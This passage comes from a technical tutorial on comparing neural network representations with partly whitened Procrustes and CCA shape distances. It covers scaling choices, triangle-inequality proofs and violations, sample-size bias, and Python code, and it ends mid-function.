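The problem also affects comparisons between layers. If each position in a convolutional layer is a separate row, a layer with a 32-by-32 grid contributes 1,024 rows per image, while a layer that averages over all positions contributes one. If the variance per row is the same in both, the singular values of the first layer are 32 times as large. A mixing-rule alpha of 0.5 in that layer is then equivalent to 0.97 in the averaged one, so using the same alpha for both does not regularize them equally. Williams and colleagues compared layers like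 these in the NAS-Bench-101 networks, but at alpha = 1, where the number of rows has no such effect.

They did use alpha = 0.5 in an experiment on how quickly distances settle as the number of inputs, m, grows. Their published formula does not divide X'X by m, so the meaning of alpha gradually changes as m grows. A plot of distance against m therefore combines this change with sampling error.

### Putting the data on a common scale

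Dividing X'X by the number of inputs, m, before whitening, as Lange and colleagues do in their 2022 preprint, removes the drift. Up to a factor that cancels, the division replaces s in the mixing rule with s/√m, the standard deviation of the activity along that direction. For A and B, with four images, the standard deviations are 1.5 and 0.5. At alpha = 0.5, the mixing rule changes these to 1.25 and 0.75, and the resulting angle is 42.7 degrees. Without the division, the angle is 36.9 degrees, so specifying both the mixing rule and alpha = 0.5 is not enough to identify a single distance. With the division, the angle stays at 42.7 degrees if each image appears 100 times.

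The units still matter after this division. Multiplying both networks' activations by 10 changes the angle from 42.7 to 28.8 degrees. *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the same work, mistakenly lists the angular distance as scale-invariant at intermediate values of alpha, on the grounds that it divides by the norms of the whitened matrices. Dividing by the norms removes the overall size of each whitened matrix, but the original scale has already affected the ratios between directions during whitening. At alpha = 0.5, the paper's formula puts network A 10.4 degrees from a copy with all activations multiplied by 10. The paper's results are unaffected because it reports shape distances only at alpha = 1.

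To remove the units as well, one can scale each network so that its mean variance per neuron is 1. In terms of the centred matrix, this means dividing X by √mu, where

mu = ||X||² / n

is the mean eigenvalue of X'X. Since mu grows in proportion to the number of inputs and to the square of the units, both cancel, and there is no need to divide by m separately. Each network uses its own mu, so a network and its rescaled copy are again at distance zero.

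It is better to fix the mean variance than the total. If one scales every matrix to norm 1, a layer with 512 neurons has typical singular values of about 0.04. At alpha = 0.5, the mixing rule then raises nearly all of them to just above 0.5, which gives a result close to CCA, while the ridge rule stays close to Procrustes distance. The same alpha would have a quite different effect in a narrow layer. However, the mean variance, mu, depends on which neurons one includes. Doubling a layer's width by adding silent neurons or columns of zeros halves mu. One should therefore calculate mu before any padding, and decide beforehand what to do with neurons that never respond.

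For A and B, mu is 5 and the scaled variances are 1.8 and 0.2. At alpha = 0.5, the angles become 43.6 degrees for the mixing rule, 37.4 for the ridge rule and 41.4 for the power rule. Scaling makes each rule reproducible, but the rules still disagree, and the order of the mixing and ridge rules has reversed. This is because the second direction now has a singular value below 1, where the mixing rule raises small directions towards the others while the ridge rule leaves them small.

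The power rule needs none of this preparation, which is a strong reason to use it when comparing recordings with different units or layers with different numbers of rows. Its weakness is that at low alpha it greatly magnifies directions with small singular values. At alpha = 0.1, for example, a singular value of 0.0001 becomes 0.40. The ridge rule protects better against noise in these directions, provided the scale is fixed first.

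Since netrep includes only the mixing rule, using one of the others means transforming the data first. The function below scales a network to a mean variance of 1 and applies any of the three rules, for alpha above 0:

```python
import numpy as np

def partly_whiten(X, alpha, rule):
    X = X - X.mean(axis=0)
    U, s, Vt = np.linalg.svd(X, full_matrices=False)
    s = s * np.sqrt(X.shape[1]) / np.linalg.norm(s)
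    if rule == "mixing":
        w = np.where(s > 1e-6, alpha * s + (1 - alpha), 0)
    elif rule == "ridge":
        w = s / np.sqrt((1 - alpha) * s**2 + alpha)
    elif rule == "power":
        w = s**alpha
    else:
        raise ValueError("unknown rule")
    return (U * w) @ Vt
```

After applying it to both networks, one passes the results to `LinearMetric(alpha=1)`, which only has to find the rotation. For A and B at alpha = 0.5, the scores should be 0.76 radians with the mixing rule, 0.65 with the ridge rule and 0.72 with the power rule.

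## When the triangle inequality holds and when it fails

The angular distance obeys the triangle inequality at every fixed alpha from 0 to 1 with the mixing, ridge or power rule. Williams and colleagues prove this by showing that searching for the best rotation never breaks the inequality, then applying that result to partly whitened matrices. The proof assumes that each network has the same whitened matrix in all its comparisons. This assumption is easy to break in practice, for instance by tuning alpha separately for each pair of networks.

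### Rotating one matrix onto another

Let g(X, Y) be a distance between two matrices exactly as they stand, with no rotation. It can be the Euclidean distance ||X − Y|| or the angle between X and Y. The shape distance is then

h(X, Y) = the minimum of g(X, YQ) over all orthogonal matrices Q

The proof needs three facts (as before, rotations include reflections):

- g itself obeys the triangle inequality.
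- Rotating both matrices in the same way does not change g, so g(XQ, YQ) = g(X, Y).
- One rotation followed by another is again a rotation, and so is the inverse of a rotation.

Take a third matrix Z. Let P be the best rotation of Z onto X, and let R be the best rotation of Y onto Z. Applying R and then P to Y gives YRP, which is one way of rotating Y towards X but perhaps not the best one. Therefore

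h(X, Y) ≤ g(X, YRP)

The triangle inequality for g allows a detour through ZP, which is Z after its rotation onto X:

g(X, YRP) ≤ g(X, ZP) + g(ZP, YRP)

Both matrices in the last term end with the rotation P, so we can drop it:

g(ZP, YRP) = g(Z, YR)

Since P and R were the best rotations, g(X, ZP) is h(X, Z) and g(Z, YR) is h(Z, Y). Putting the lines together gives

h(X, Y) ≤ h(X, Z) + h(Z, Y)

The same facts make the distance symmetric. If Q is the best rotation of Y onto X, its inverse rotates X onto Y and leaves the same distance between them, so the minimum is the same in both directions.

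The second fact explains why the method whitens first and then rotates, instead of allowing any linear map in the alignment as linear regression does. Linear regression is not symmetric. Let D be a network with a single neuron that responds exactly like network A's cat-or-truck neuron. A linear map of A reproduces D perfectly, so the gap in that direction is 0. No linear map of D reproduces A's day-or-night neuron, so the gap in the other direction is 1.

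### The inequality for angles

For Euclidean distance, the triangle inequality is the familiar rule that one side of a triangle is never longer than the other two together. For angles, it needs a short proof, which Williams and colleagues give in their supplement.

Scale X, Y and Z to norm 1. Let a be the angle between X and Z, and b the angle between Z and Y. Split X into a part along Z and a part at right angles to it, and do the same for Y:

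X = Z cos a + U sin a

Y = Z cos b + V sin b

Here U and V have norm 1 and are at right angles to Z. (The supplement omits the step of scaling U and V to norm 1, which its formulas require.) The cosine of the angle between X and Y is the sum of the products of their entries. Most of the terms vanish, leaving

cos a cos b + (the same sum for U and V) · sin a sin b

For two matrices of norm 1, that sum is never below −1. The cosine is therefore at least cos a cos b − sin a sin b, which equals cos(a + b). A larger cosine means a smaller angle, so the angle between X and Y is at most a + b. If a + b is more than 180 degrees, the bound still holds because no angle between two matrices exceeds 180 degrees.

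### Adding the whitening

All three rules compute a network's partly whitened matrix, f(X), from that network's own activations. The regularized distance between X and Y is h(f(X), f(Y)). The triangle inequality for h holds for any three matrices, including f(X), f(Y) and f(Z), so it holds for the regularized distance whatever function f is. Lange and colleagues also describe the distance as an embedding of each network followed by a metric on the embedded points.

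Other steps that use one network at a time, such as centring, scaling a network to a mean variance of 1, and leaving its empty directions at zero, therefore preserve the triangle inequality too. The mixing rule jumps suddenly when a faint direction disappears, which is a problem for reliability but does not violate the inequality.

Each network may even have its own alpha. Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks*, write the general shape distance with a separate, fixed preprocessing function for every network, and it remains a metric. (Their paper also uses the letter alpha for something else, a weight from 0 to 2 that sets how much the average responses count relative to the noise.)

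However, using separate alphas changes what the distance measures. Suppose we copy network A exactly and use alpha = 0 for the copy and alpha = 1 for the original. Their singular values become (1, 1) and (3, 1), and the angle between them is 26.6 degrees, even though the networks are identical. Computing alpha from each network's activations with a fixed formula avoids this, since identical networks then get the same alpha.

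It is also safe to combine distances at several alphas if every pair uses the same set of alphas. The average of the distances at alpha = 0, 0.5 and 1 obeys the triangle inequality because each of the three distances does. The largest of the three also obeys it. At the alpha that gives the largest distance from X to Y, the detour through Z is at least as long as the direct distance, and taking the largest value for each leg cannot shorten the detour.

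### Choosing alpha separately for each pair

The smallest of the distances has no such guarantee, and neither does any other choice of alpha that varies from pair to pair.

To see why, we can add a third network, E, that also has singular values (3, 1) and the same cat-or-truck direction as A and B. Its second direction separates near objects from distant ones. Four images allow only three uncorrelated distinctions, so we assume a larger set in which all four distinctions are uncorrelated. Every pair among A, B and E is then 60 degrees apart at alpha = 0 and 25.8 degrees apart at alpha = 1.

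If we use alpha = 0 for A and B but alpha = 1 for the two pairs that include E, the distance from A to B is 60 degrees, but the path through E is 51.7 degrees (about 25.8 for each leg). This violates the triangle inequality. Under the mixing rule, the inequality fails whenever alpha for A and B is below about 0.14 and alpha for the other two pairs stays at 1.

Different pairs could get different alphas by accident if someone merges distances from two analyses with different settings. Someone might also tune alpha separately for each pair on purpose, to give each pair the alignment that suits it best. In the extreme case, they would report each pair's smallest angle over all alphas.

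That choice can violate the triangle inequality by a wide margin. Let A* be a copy of A with the two singular values swapped, so that the cat-or-truck direction has 1 and the day-or-night direction has 3. A and A* carry the same information, so their distance is zero at alpha = 0. A and B are closest at alpha = 1, where they are 25.8 degrees apart. A* and B share only the cat-or-truck direction, which is the small one in A* and the large one in B. Their cosine never exceeds 0.5 at any alpha under any of the three rules, so their smallest distance is 60 degrees, although the path from A* to B through A is only 25.8 degrees.

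The two short sides of the triangle use different standards, since A is close to A* when variance is ignored and close to B when variance is counted. A* and B are not close under either standard, but combining the two short distances would imply that they are.

### Using one minus the correlation

Many studies turn a similarity score into a distance by subtracting it from 1. With CCA, this gives 1 minus the mean canonical correlation. More generally, it gives 1 minus the cosine of the angular distance. This quantity violates the triangle inequality even when alpha is the same for every pair.

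Consider three networks with one neuron each. Treat each neuron's responses as an arrow of length 1, and let the arrows point at 0, 30 and 60 degrees. Whitening only changes the length of a single neuron's arrow, so these angles are the same at every alpha. The scores are:

| Pair | Angle | 1 − cosine |
|---|---|---|
| First and middle | 30° | 0.134 |
| Middle and last | 30° | 0.134 |
| First and last | 60° | 0.5 |

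The angles add up exactly, but the scores on the right violate the triangle inequality because the direct distance of 0.5 is larger than the detour's total of 0.268.

The score, 1 minus the cosine, can violate the triangle inequality because it behaves like a squared distance. For two matrices of norm 1, it equals half the squared Euclidean distance between them after alignment. Doubling a small angle therefore roughly quadruples the score, but under the triangle inequality it could at most double. If Z lies exactly halfway between X and Y, at an angle t from each, the score between X and Y is 1 + cos t times the sum of the scores from X to Z and from Z to Y. This factor is 1.87 in the table and approaches 2 as the networks become more alike.

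Such a halfway point exists for any two networks. Lange and colleagues give a formula for the shortest path between two aligned representations, and at alpha = 1 the midpoint of that path is a possible representation. A violation appears in a study when its collection contains a network close enough to one of these paths. Williams and colleagues therefore expected more violations in large collections with many similar networks.

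They looked for violations in two data sets, measuring distance as 1 minus the cosine at alpha = 1. The first contained responses from 48 regions of the mouse brain to a film clip, which gives 1,128 pairs. In 17 of those pairs, or 1.5 percent, a detour through at least one other region was shorter than the direct distance. The second contained 2,000 image classifiers from NAS-Bench-101. In the networks' first layer, 10,128 of 100,000 randomly sampled pairs had violations, about 10 percent. The second rate may be higher partly because each pair of classifiers has up to 1,998 possible detours, while each pair of brain regions has 46.

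They also tested a common form of representational similarity analysis, which compares networks by how each one ranks pairs of inputs from most to least similar. It violated the triangle inequality in 14 of the 1,128 pairs of brain regions.

To test whether the choice of score affects later analysis, they grouped the brain regions into a tree by hierarchical clustering, once with 1 minus the cosine and once with the angle. The two trees were 85.1 percent similar. The difference can't all be attributed to the violations, because they used Ward's method, which depends on the sizes of the distances as well as their order. Switching to the angle changes all the sizes, including those of the pairs with no violation. Single-linkage and complete-linkage clustering depend only on the order, which is the same for both scores, so they would produce the same groupings with either score.

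A list of nearest neighbours also depends only on the order of the distances if a program computes every distance, but programs that skip comparisons to save time rely on the triangle inequality. Suppose a program is searching for the network closest to the one at 0 degrees. It has already computed that the network at 60 degrees scores 0.5 from the target and 0.134 from the network at 30 degrees. If the score were a true metric, the network at 30 degrees would be at least 0.5 − 0.134 = 0.366 from the target. If the program has already found a network that scores 0.2 from the target, it will therefore skip the one at 30 degrees. That network actually scores 0.134 from the target, so the program misses the nearest neighbour.

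Taking the arccosine restores the triangle inequality, as does taking the square root of 1 minus the cosine. The square root equals the Euclidean distance between the aligned matrices divided by √2. With the square root, the detour in the example is 0.366 + 0.366 = 0.732, which is longer than the direct distance of 0.707.

### Networks of different widths

Comparing networks of different widths often introduces a per-pair choice that is easier to overlook. A natural way to compare two such layers is to reduce the wider one to as many principal components as the narrower one has neurons. A 512-neuron layer then keeps its 128 largest components when compared with a 128-neuron layer but 256 when compared with a 256-neuron layer, so the matrix representing it depends on which layer it is compared with.

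Network D has a single cat-or-truck neuron. To compare A with D, we reduce A to one dimension, which keeps only its cat-or-truck direction, so the distance is zero. The distance between B and D is zero for the same reason. A and B both have two neurons, so we compare them without reducing either, and their different second directions make the distance between them positive, which violates the triangle inequality.

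| Method | A to D | D to B | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce to the narrower width, alpha = 0 | 0° | 0° | 60° |
| Reduce to the narrower width, alpha = 1 | 0° | 0° | 25.8° |
| No reduction, alpha = 0 | 45° | 45° | 60° |
| No reduction, alpha = 1 | 18.4° | 18.4° | 25.8° |

In the first two rows, A and B are both identical to D but not to each other, which violates the triangle inequality. Conventional CCA has the same violation, even without PCA and even after taking the arccosine, because it averages a single correlation of 1 for A and D but correlations of 1 and 0 for A and B.

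One solution is to reduce every network to the same width, as Williams and colleagues did with the brain regions. This can discard much of the variance when one recording is much smaller than the rest. In recordings from the mouse visual cortex, Duong and colleagues had between 19 and 110 neurons per session and reduced every session to 19 components. On average, the components retained 83 percent of the variance in responses to striped patterns and 76 percent in responses to natural scenes.

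The last two rows of the table avoid this loss by whitening each network at its own width and using the rectangular formula for the distance. Harvey and colleagues prove that the triangle inequality still holds in that case, using the identity that expresses the distance through XX' and YY', matrices whose size does not depend on the number of neurons. A more elementary argument is to add columns of zeros to the whitened matrices until all are as wide as the widest. This leaves every distance unchanged and puts all the networks in the same space, where the earlier proof applies.

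### The Euclidean score in netrep

The Euclidean score in Williams's netrep package counts padded columns as if they contained activity, which breaks the triangle inequality when alpha is below 1. The `fit` method pads the narrower network in each pair to the width of the wider one before calling `whiten`, so `whiten` shrinks the narrower network's matrix more when its partner has more columns.

Consider a wide version of network D with 100 identical neurons, each responding with 0.15 to cats and −0.15 to trucks. Its singular value is still 3. At alpha = 0.5, netrep gives the whitened matrix of A a norm of 3.16 when the partner is B, but only 1.30 when the partner is the wide D. The resulting Euclidean scores are:

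- A to B: 2.00
- A to the wide D: 0.58
- the wide D to B: 0.58

The detour is 1.17 (before rounding) and the direct distance is 2, which violates the triangle inequality. The angular score avoids this problem because the shrinking does not change it. The Euclidean score also avoids it at alpha = 1, where `whiten` returns the data unchanged.

The package has an automated test of the triangle inequality for this metric, at alpha = 0, 0.5 and 1. The test cannot detect the error because it uses the angular score and all three of its networks have 30 neurons. Padding every network to the width of the widest before calling netrep restores the inequality, but adding a wider network to the collection then changes all the existing Euclidean scores. With the earlier remedy, whitening each network before padding it, adding a wider network does not change the existing scores.

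### When the minimum is not exact

The first line of the proof assumes that h(X, Y) is the true minimum over rotations. The singular value decomposition finds this minimum exactly for the distances discussed so far, but some related distances have no such formula. Duong and colleagues compare networks whose responses to the same input vary randomly, and they have to search for the best rotation step by step. For one of their distances, estimation errors caused small violations of the triangle inequality, which they corrected by adjusting the distance matrix, a procedure called metric repair. The netrep documentation also warns that the search can stop at a rotation that is not the best, and recommends running it from several starting points.

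Held-out distances lose the guarantee for a similar reason, because their rotations are fitted to other inputs. The proof also requires every pair to be compared on the same inputs. If animals 1 and 2 saw one set of images in common and animals 2 and 3 saw another, animal 2 has a different matrix in each comparison.

It is easy to check a finished distance matrix directly:

```python
def worst_violation(D):
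    return max((D - D[:, [k]] - D[[k], :]).max() for k in range(len(D)))
```

For each intermediate network k, the function subtracts the length of the detour through k from every direct distance and returns the largest difference. The result is zero if the inequality always holds. For A, B and E with alpha chosen per pair, the result would be 8.3 degrees, or 0.145 radians. Differences around 0.00000001 radians are usually rounding error, which the arccosine magnifies when two networks are nearly identical. The tests in netrep use a tolerance of 0.000001.

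Passing this check does not prove that the method is sound. Choosing alpha separately for each pair may cause no violations among 20 networks but cause one when someone adds a twenty-first.

### What a distance of zero means

For any alpha, the angular distance between two networks is zero when their partly whitened matrices differ only by a rotation and an overall scaling. The angular Procrustes distance ignores rotations and rescalings of the activations, whereas CCA ignores every invertible linear map.

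Under the power rule, the ignored transformations are rotations and rescalings for every alpha above 0. If s^alpha is proportional to t^alpha in every direction, then s is also proportional to t, so the two networks differ only by a rotation and a rescaling. At alpha = 0, the ignored transformations include all invertible linear maps.

The distance itself has no such jump. Here is the mixing-rule angle between A and the copy of A with its second neuron tripled:

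| Alpha | Angle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26.6° |
| 0.5 | 18.4° |
| 0.1 | 5.2° |
| 0.01 | 0.6° |
| 0 | 0° |

At alpha = 0.01, tripling the second neuron barely affects the distance. But a larger stretch requires a smaller alpha to keep the effect small. If we multiply the second neuron by 1,000 instead of 3, the angle at alpha = 0.01 is 40.3 degrees. A small positive alpha therefore can't replace alpha = 0 if the analysis requires that linear maps make no difference.

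Between the two ends, the mixing rule depends on units, so it can give a nonzero distance between a network and a rescaled copy of itself. At alpha = 0.5, network A is 3.4 degrees from a copy with all activations doubled.

On the other hand, some networks that differ in more than scale are at distance zero. Take a network with the same directions as A but singular values (7, 3). At alpha = 0.5 these become (4, 2), which is exactly twice A's values of (2, 1), so the angle is zero. In general, the mixing rule cannot distinguish singular values t from singular values

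s = c·t + (c − 1)(1 − alpha)/alpha

for any number c above 1. With c = 2 and alpha = 0.5, this turns 3 into 7 and 1 into 3. Since the formula contains alpha, the coincidence holds at one intermediate setting only. As alpha falls from 1, the angle between these two networks goes from 4.8 degrees to zero at alpha = 0.5, rises to 2.7 degrees at alpha = 0.25, and returns to zero at alpha = 0.

Whether the mixing rule ignores a linear map also depends on the network the map is applied to. The map that takes A to the new network multiplies the first direction by 7/3 and the second by 3. At alpha = 0.5, the rule ignores this map when it is applied to A, but applying it to A*, whose singular values are 1 and 3, gives a network 8.1 degrees from A*.

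This is consistent with the proof. Two networks at distance zero from each other are at equal distances from every third network, so one can treat them as a single point, and the triangle inequality holds for these points. The distance is therefore a metric on groups of equivalent representations. At intermediate alpha, however, these groups are hard to interpret because they do not correspond to any natural idea of two networks being the same.

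The ridge rule has similar coincidences. At alpha = 0.5, it puts singular values (3, 1) and (4.24, 1.05) at distance zero.

Scaling each network to a mean variance of 1 before whitening makes the distance independent of units. It also removes these coincidences for networks of equal width. In the mixing-rule formula above, a c greater than 1 would make every singular value of one network larger than the corresponding value in the other, which is impossible if both have the same total variance. With this scaling, the networks with singular values (3, 1) and (7, 3) are 2.4 degrees apart under the mixing rule at alpha = 0.5. At every alpha above 0, a distance of zero then means that the two representations differ only by a rotation and a rescaling.

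## How many inputs each setting needs

Two unrelated directions of activity will show some correlation by chance over any finite set of inputs. The search for the best rotation fits these chance correlations, so the distance comes out too small. Whitening makes this worse because it gives more weight to low-variance directions and their chance correlations, so a low alpha generally needs more inputs than a high one.

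### No more inputs than neurons

In the extreme case, full whitening puts every pair of networks at distance zero. Kornblith and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let X and Y be two matrices with m rows, n columns and rank m, so n is at least m. Suppose a similarity index s is invariant to invertible linear maps, meaning s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible matrix A. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

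To prove this, add n − m rows orthogonal to the existing rows of X to make a square invertible matrix X₊. Do the same to Y to get Y₊, and let A = X₊⁻¹Y₊. Then X₊A = Y₊, and the first m rows of this equation are XA = Y. An invertible linear map therefore turns X exactly into Y, whatever the two networks compute. If Z = Y, the index gives X and Y the same similarity as Y and itself.

With centring, the problem starts at m − 1 neurons instead of m, because a centred matrix has rank at most m − 1. When both networks reach that rank, the columns of Ux and of Uy both span the space of patterns over the m inputs that sum to zero, so all the canonical correlations are 1.

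With only four images, adding one faint neuron to each of networks A and B reduces the CCA angle between them from 60 degrees to zero. A's new neuron separates left from right and B's separates day from night, each with singular value 0.1. Four images allow only three uncorrelated distinctions, so this third neuron gives each network full rank. The Procrustes angle falls only from 25.8 to 23.2 degrees.

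Wide layers reach this point easily. Flattening a convolutional layer with a 32-by-32 grid and 64 channels gives 65,536 neurons, but CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, has only 50,000 training images. Kornblith and colleagues remark that it is unnatural for a similarity index to need more examples than the network needed for training.

The degeneracy also fades gradually as inputs are added. Two n-dimensional subspaces of an (m − 1)-dimensional space must share at least 2n − m + 1 dimensions, and each shared dimension gives a canonical correlation of 1. With 100 neurons and 151 inputs, at least half of the correlations are 1, so the CCA angle cannot exceed 60 degrees.

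### Just above alpha = 0

Any alpha above 0 breaks the exact tie, but the three rules differ greatly in how fast the distance recovers. These are the angles between the three-neuron versions of A and B:

| Alpha | Mixing | Power | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 0.01 | 0.4° | 1.1° | 14.9° |
| 0.1 | 4.0° | 9.8° | 38.9° |
| 0.5 | 15.9° | 27.6° | 42.4° |
| 1 | 23.2° | 23.2° | 23.2° |

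Under the mixing rule, the angle is nearly proportional to alpha when alpha is small. Every pair then has a small distance that depends mostly on alpha.

The ridge rule recovers sooner because it leaves low-variance directions small, in this example from about alpha = 0.01 upwards. At alpha = 0.5, the third neurons have little influence and the first direction is much less dominant, so the disagreement over the second direction has more effect than at either end of the range.

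### How large the bias is

The size of the bias is easiest to calculate for two networks with nothing in common, whose true angle is 90 degrees. Assume that their directions are oriented at random relative to each other. Each entry of Ux'Uy is then a chance correlation, with an average square of 1/(m − 1). It follows that the squares of the singular values t1, t2, ... of Xw'Yw add up, on average, to

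||Xw||² ||Yw||² / (m − 1)

This holds for any fixed weighting of the directions, and so at any alpha. But the cosine uses the sum of the singular values, not the sum of their squares. If one direction dominates both networks, only one singular value is large and the cosine is around 1/√m. If n directions have equal weight, the same sum of squares is spread over n singular values, and the cosine can be up to √n times as large.

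Full whitening comes close to that upper limit. For wide layers with at least a few inputs per neuron, the mean canonical correlation between unrelated networks is about 0.85·√(n/m). The table uses the exact large-layer limit, which also holds for smaller samples.

| Inputs per neuron | Mean canonical correlation by chance | CCA angle (true value 90°) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0° |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 41° |
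| 2 | 0.64 | 50° |
| 5 | 0.39 | 67° |
| 10 | 0.27 | 74° |
| 100 | 0.08 | 85° |

Bringing the chance correlation down to 0.1 takes about 72 inputs per neuron, or 37,000 for a layer of 512 neurons. With 10,000 inputs, the same layer gives an angle of 79 degrees after full whitening. Procrustes distance would give over 89 degrees if a single direction held nearly all the variance, but it would do no better than CCA if the variance were equal in all directions.

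Between canonical correlation analysis and Procrustes distance, the number of inputs needed depends on how many directions the whitening makes important. Effective dimensionality is one measure of this. It is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of their squares, and it equals k when k directions share the variance equally. The layer described earlier, with one singular value of 3 and a hundred of 0.01, has an effective dimensionality of 1.0 without whitening and 101 with full whitening. At alpha = 0.5, it is 1.02 under the ridge rule, 1.8 under the power rule and 39 under the mixing rule, so alpha alone doesn't determine how many inputs are needed.

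### Convergence in trained networks

Williams and colleagues measured the effect on two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the last layer before average pooling. They computed four distances on samples with more and more inputs per neuron: one that only allowed reordering the neurons, Procrustes distance, the regularized distance at alpha = 0.5, and CCA. They repeated this on reshuffled inputs to see how much the distances varied. Distances that allowed more flexible alignments took more inputs per neuron to settle.

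This result fits the calculation above, but it comes from a single pair of networks, and the alpha = 0.5 curve also includes the effect of alpha drifting with the number of inputs.

Flattening a convolutional layer, which lets the alignment mix positions as well as channels, also increased the number of inputs needed. The Procrustes distance was still rising at 10,000 images, the whole CIFAR-10 test set, whereas it levelled off with fewer images when the alignment could mix only channels.

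### Correcting the bias

The usual estimate, called a plug-in estimate, treats the sampled inputs as if they were all the inputs that matter. Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) analyse its error for distances without whitening in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*. The norms of X and Y contribute little error because the estimates of their squares are unbiased and converge quickly. The bias comes from the sum of the singular values of X'Y, which is too large on average.

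The error has a proven upper limit if the inputs are independent and the activations are bounded. For the squared distance divided by the number of inputs, m, and the number of neurons, n, this limit is roughly proportional to n/√m. Halving the limit takes about four times as many inputs, as does keeping it constant when the number of neurons doubles. The limit is too loose for planning an experiment, because with 100 neurons and 10,000 inputs its main term is more than twice the largest possible value of the scaled squared distance.

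Their second theorem gives an actual bad case. Each neuron in two networks takes the value B or −B at random, independently of all the others. The true squared distance, divided in the same way, is 2B². When both m and n are large and m is much larger than n, the plug-in estimate falls short by

(16B²/3π)·√(n/m)

With 100 inputs per neuron, the error is 8.5 percent. The example shows that no rate better than 1/√m is possible in general. Doubling the number of neurons here, however, requires only twice as many inputs, not four times as many.

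Neither theorem covers partial whitening, but the bad case is relevant because all directions in its two random networks have equal variance, as they do after full whitening. Whitening also adds error, because one estimates the whitening matrices from the same inputs. If one computes them from a separate set of inputs and then holds them fixed, the partly whitened activations are another pair of representations, and the theorems apply to the distance between them.

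Pospisil and colleagues also propose an estimator with less bias. The sum of the singular values t is hard to estimate, but the sums of t², t⁴ and higher even powers have unbiased estimates. These are computed by multiplying together contributions from different inputs, so no input's chance fluctuation is multiplied by itself. The method then approximates t by a polynomial in t², weights the estimated sums by the polynomial's coefficients, and adds them up. The user sets the largest acceptable bias, and an optimization chooses the coefficients to balance bias against variance. A tighter limit on bias requires higher powers, whose estimates are much noisier.

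A test of the new estimator used 100 neurons from each of two versions of ResNet-50, with the cosine over 432,064 images as the true value. With the smallest samples, the plug-in cosine was up to three times too high. The new estimator was close to the true value on average but varied more from sample to sample.

The cosine was harder to estimate in recordings from the mouse visual cortex. Each comparison used groups of 40 neurons from the same animal, drawn from those with the clearest responses. With 400 images, the confidence intervals for the cosine ran from 0 to 1. With about 2,800 images, or 70 per neuron, the cosine was most likely between 0.25 and 0.75, which corresponds to angles from 76 to 41 degrees. In comparisons of a group with itself on repeated showings of the same images, where the true cosine was 1, the plug-in estimate was the more accurate of the two.

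The bias can also distort comparisons between networks, because a difference in measured similarity may come from how variance is spread across directions rather than from what the networks have in common. In 1,000 random subsets of ResNet-50 neurons, with 50 images each, the plug-in bias had a correlation of −0.31 with effective dimensionality. The negative sign is surprising because unrelated networks have a larger bias when more directions contribute. However, the bias also depends on how similar the subsets really are, and the correlation does not separate the two effects.

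Recent work has made more progress with a different measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which has a simple correction because it is based on the sum of t². *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) uses the corrected version with 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 or 2,048 neurons. When it shuffles the pairing between the two networks' inputs as a control, which destroys any real correspondence, the corrected CKA stays below 0.0006. For CCA, the same sample would be too small to ignore the problem, because two unrelated layers of 2,048 neurons would still have a mean canonical correlation of about 0.24 and an angle of 76 degrees.

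The shuffling control works equally well for regularized shape metrics. One shuffles the rows of Y, recomputes the distance at the chosen alpha, and measures how far it is below 90 degrees.

### Held-out distances

Fitting chance correlations does not lower a distance computed on held-out inputs, because the means, the whitening matrices and the rotation all come from other inputs.

In an example notebook in the netrep package, Williams generates 64 networks of pure noise, each with 64 neurons and 1,024 inputs, and compares them at alpha = 1. The average distance is 1.36 radians (77.8 degrees) on the inputs used for fitting and 1.57 radians (90.0 degrees) on new inputs. The formula 0.85·√(n/m) predicts 77.7 degrees for the inputs used for fitting.

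A gap between the two values shows that the fitted alignment relies partly on chance. At alpha = 1, the true distance lies between them on average, apart from small errors in the norms. The fitted rotation does at least as well on its own inputs as the true best rotation, but no better on new inputs. A large held-out distance alone therefore doesn't show that two networks differ, because the fit may have had too few inputs to find a good rotation. Below alpha = 1, the true distance need not lie between the two values, because the whitening also changes with the sample. (Some researchers also use held-out scores to choose alpha, which raises separate questions.)

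Under the mixing rule, directions in which the fitting inputs do not vary can dominate the score, and such directions always exist when there are fewer fitting inputs than neurons. Suppose we fit A's whitening on only the two daytime images. The day-or-night neuron does not vary, so netrep clips its variance and, at alpha = 0.5, scales the neuron's output by about 1,600. For a night image, that neuron's output is then about 1,600 in size and the cat-or-truck neuron's is 1.1, before a rescaling that affects both equally. Under the ridge rule, they would be 1.4 and 0.9.

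Held-out distances can also violate the triangle inequality, because the rotation that is best on the fitting inputs may not be best on new ones.

Three networks with one neuron each are enough to show this. If we treat each neuron's responses as a vector, the only possible "rotations" are to keep the vector or flip its sign.

| | X | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow on the fitting inputs | 0° | 50° | 100° |
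| Arrow on the new inputs | 0° | 10° | 20° |

On the fitting inputs, arrows X and Y are more than 90 degrees apart, so the best alignment flips one of them. It leaves the other two pairs unflipped. On the new inputs, X and Z are 10 degrees apart, as are Z and Y, but the unnecessary flip puts X and Y 160 degrees apart.

One way to restore the triangle inequality is to fit a single rotation for each network, for example by aligning all the networks to a common average, and use it in every comparison. The held-out distances are then angles between fixed matrices, which satisfy the inequality. However, the rotations are no longer the best ones for each pair, even on the inputs used to fit them.

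### Checking whether there are enough inputs

The most direct check is to recompute the distance on growing subsets of the inputs at several values of alpha. The code below does this for the ridge rule and prints the training and held-out angles. It scales each network to a mean variance of 1 so that alpha means the same thing at every subset size.

```python
import numpy as np

def fit_whitening(X, alpha):
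    mean = X.mean(axis=0)
    lam, V = np.linalg.eigh((X - mean).T @ (X - mean))
    lam = np.maximum(lam, 0) / lam.mean()
    return mean, (V / np.sqrt((1 - alpha) * lam + alpha)) @ V.T

def angles(X, Y, X_new, Y_new, alpha):
    mx, Zx = fit_whitening(X, alpha)
    my, Zy = fit_whitening(Y, alpha)
    U, _, Vt = np.linalg.svd(((X - mx) @ Zx).T @ ((Y - my) @ Zy),
                             full_matrices=False)
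    result = []
    for P, Q in [(X, Y), (X_new, Y_new)]:
        P, Q = (P - mx) @ Zx, (Q - my) @ Zy
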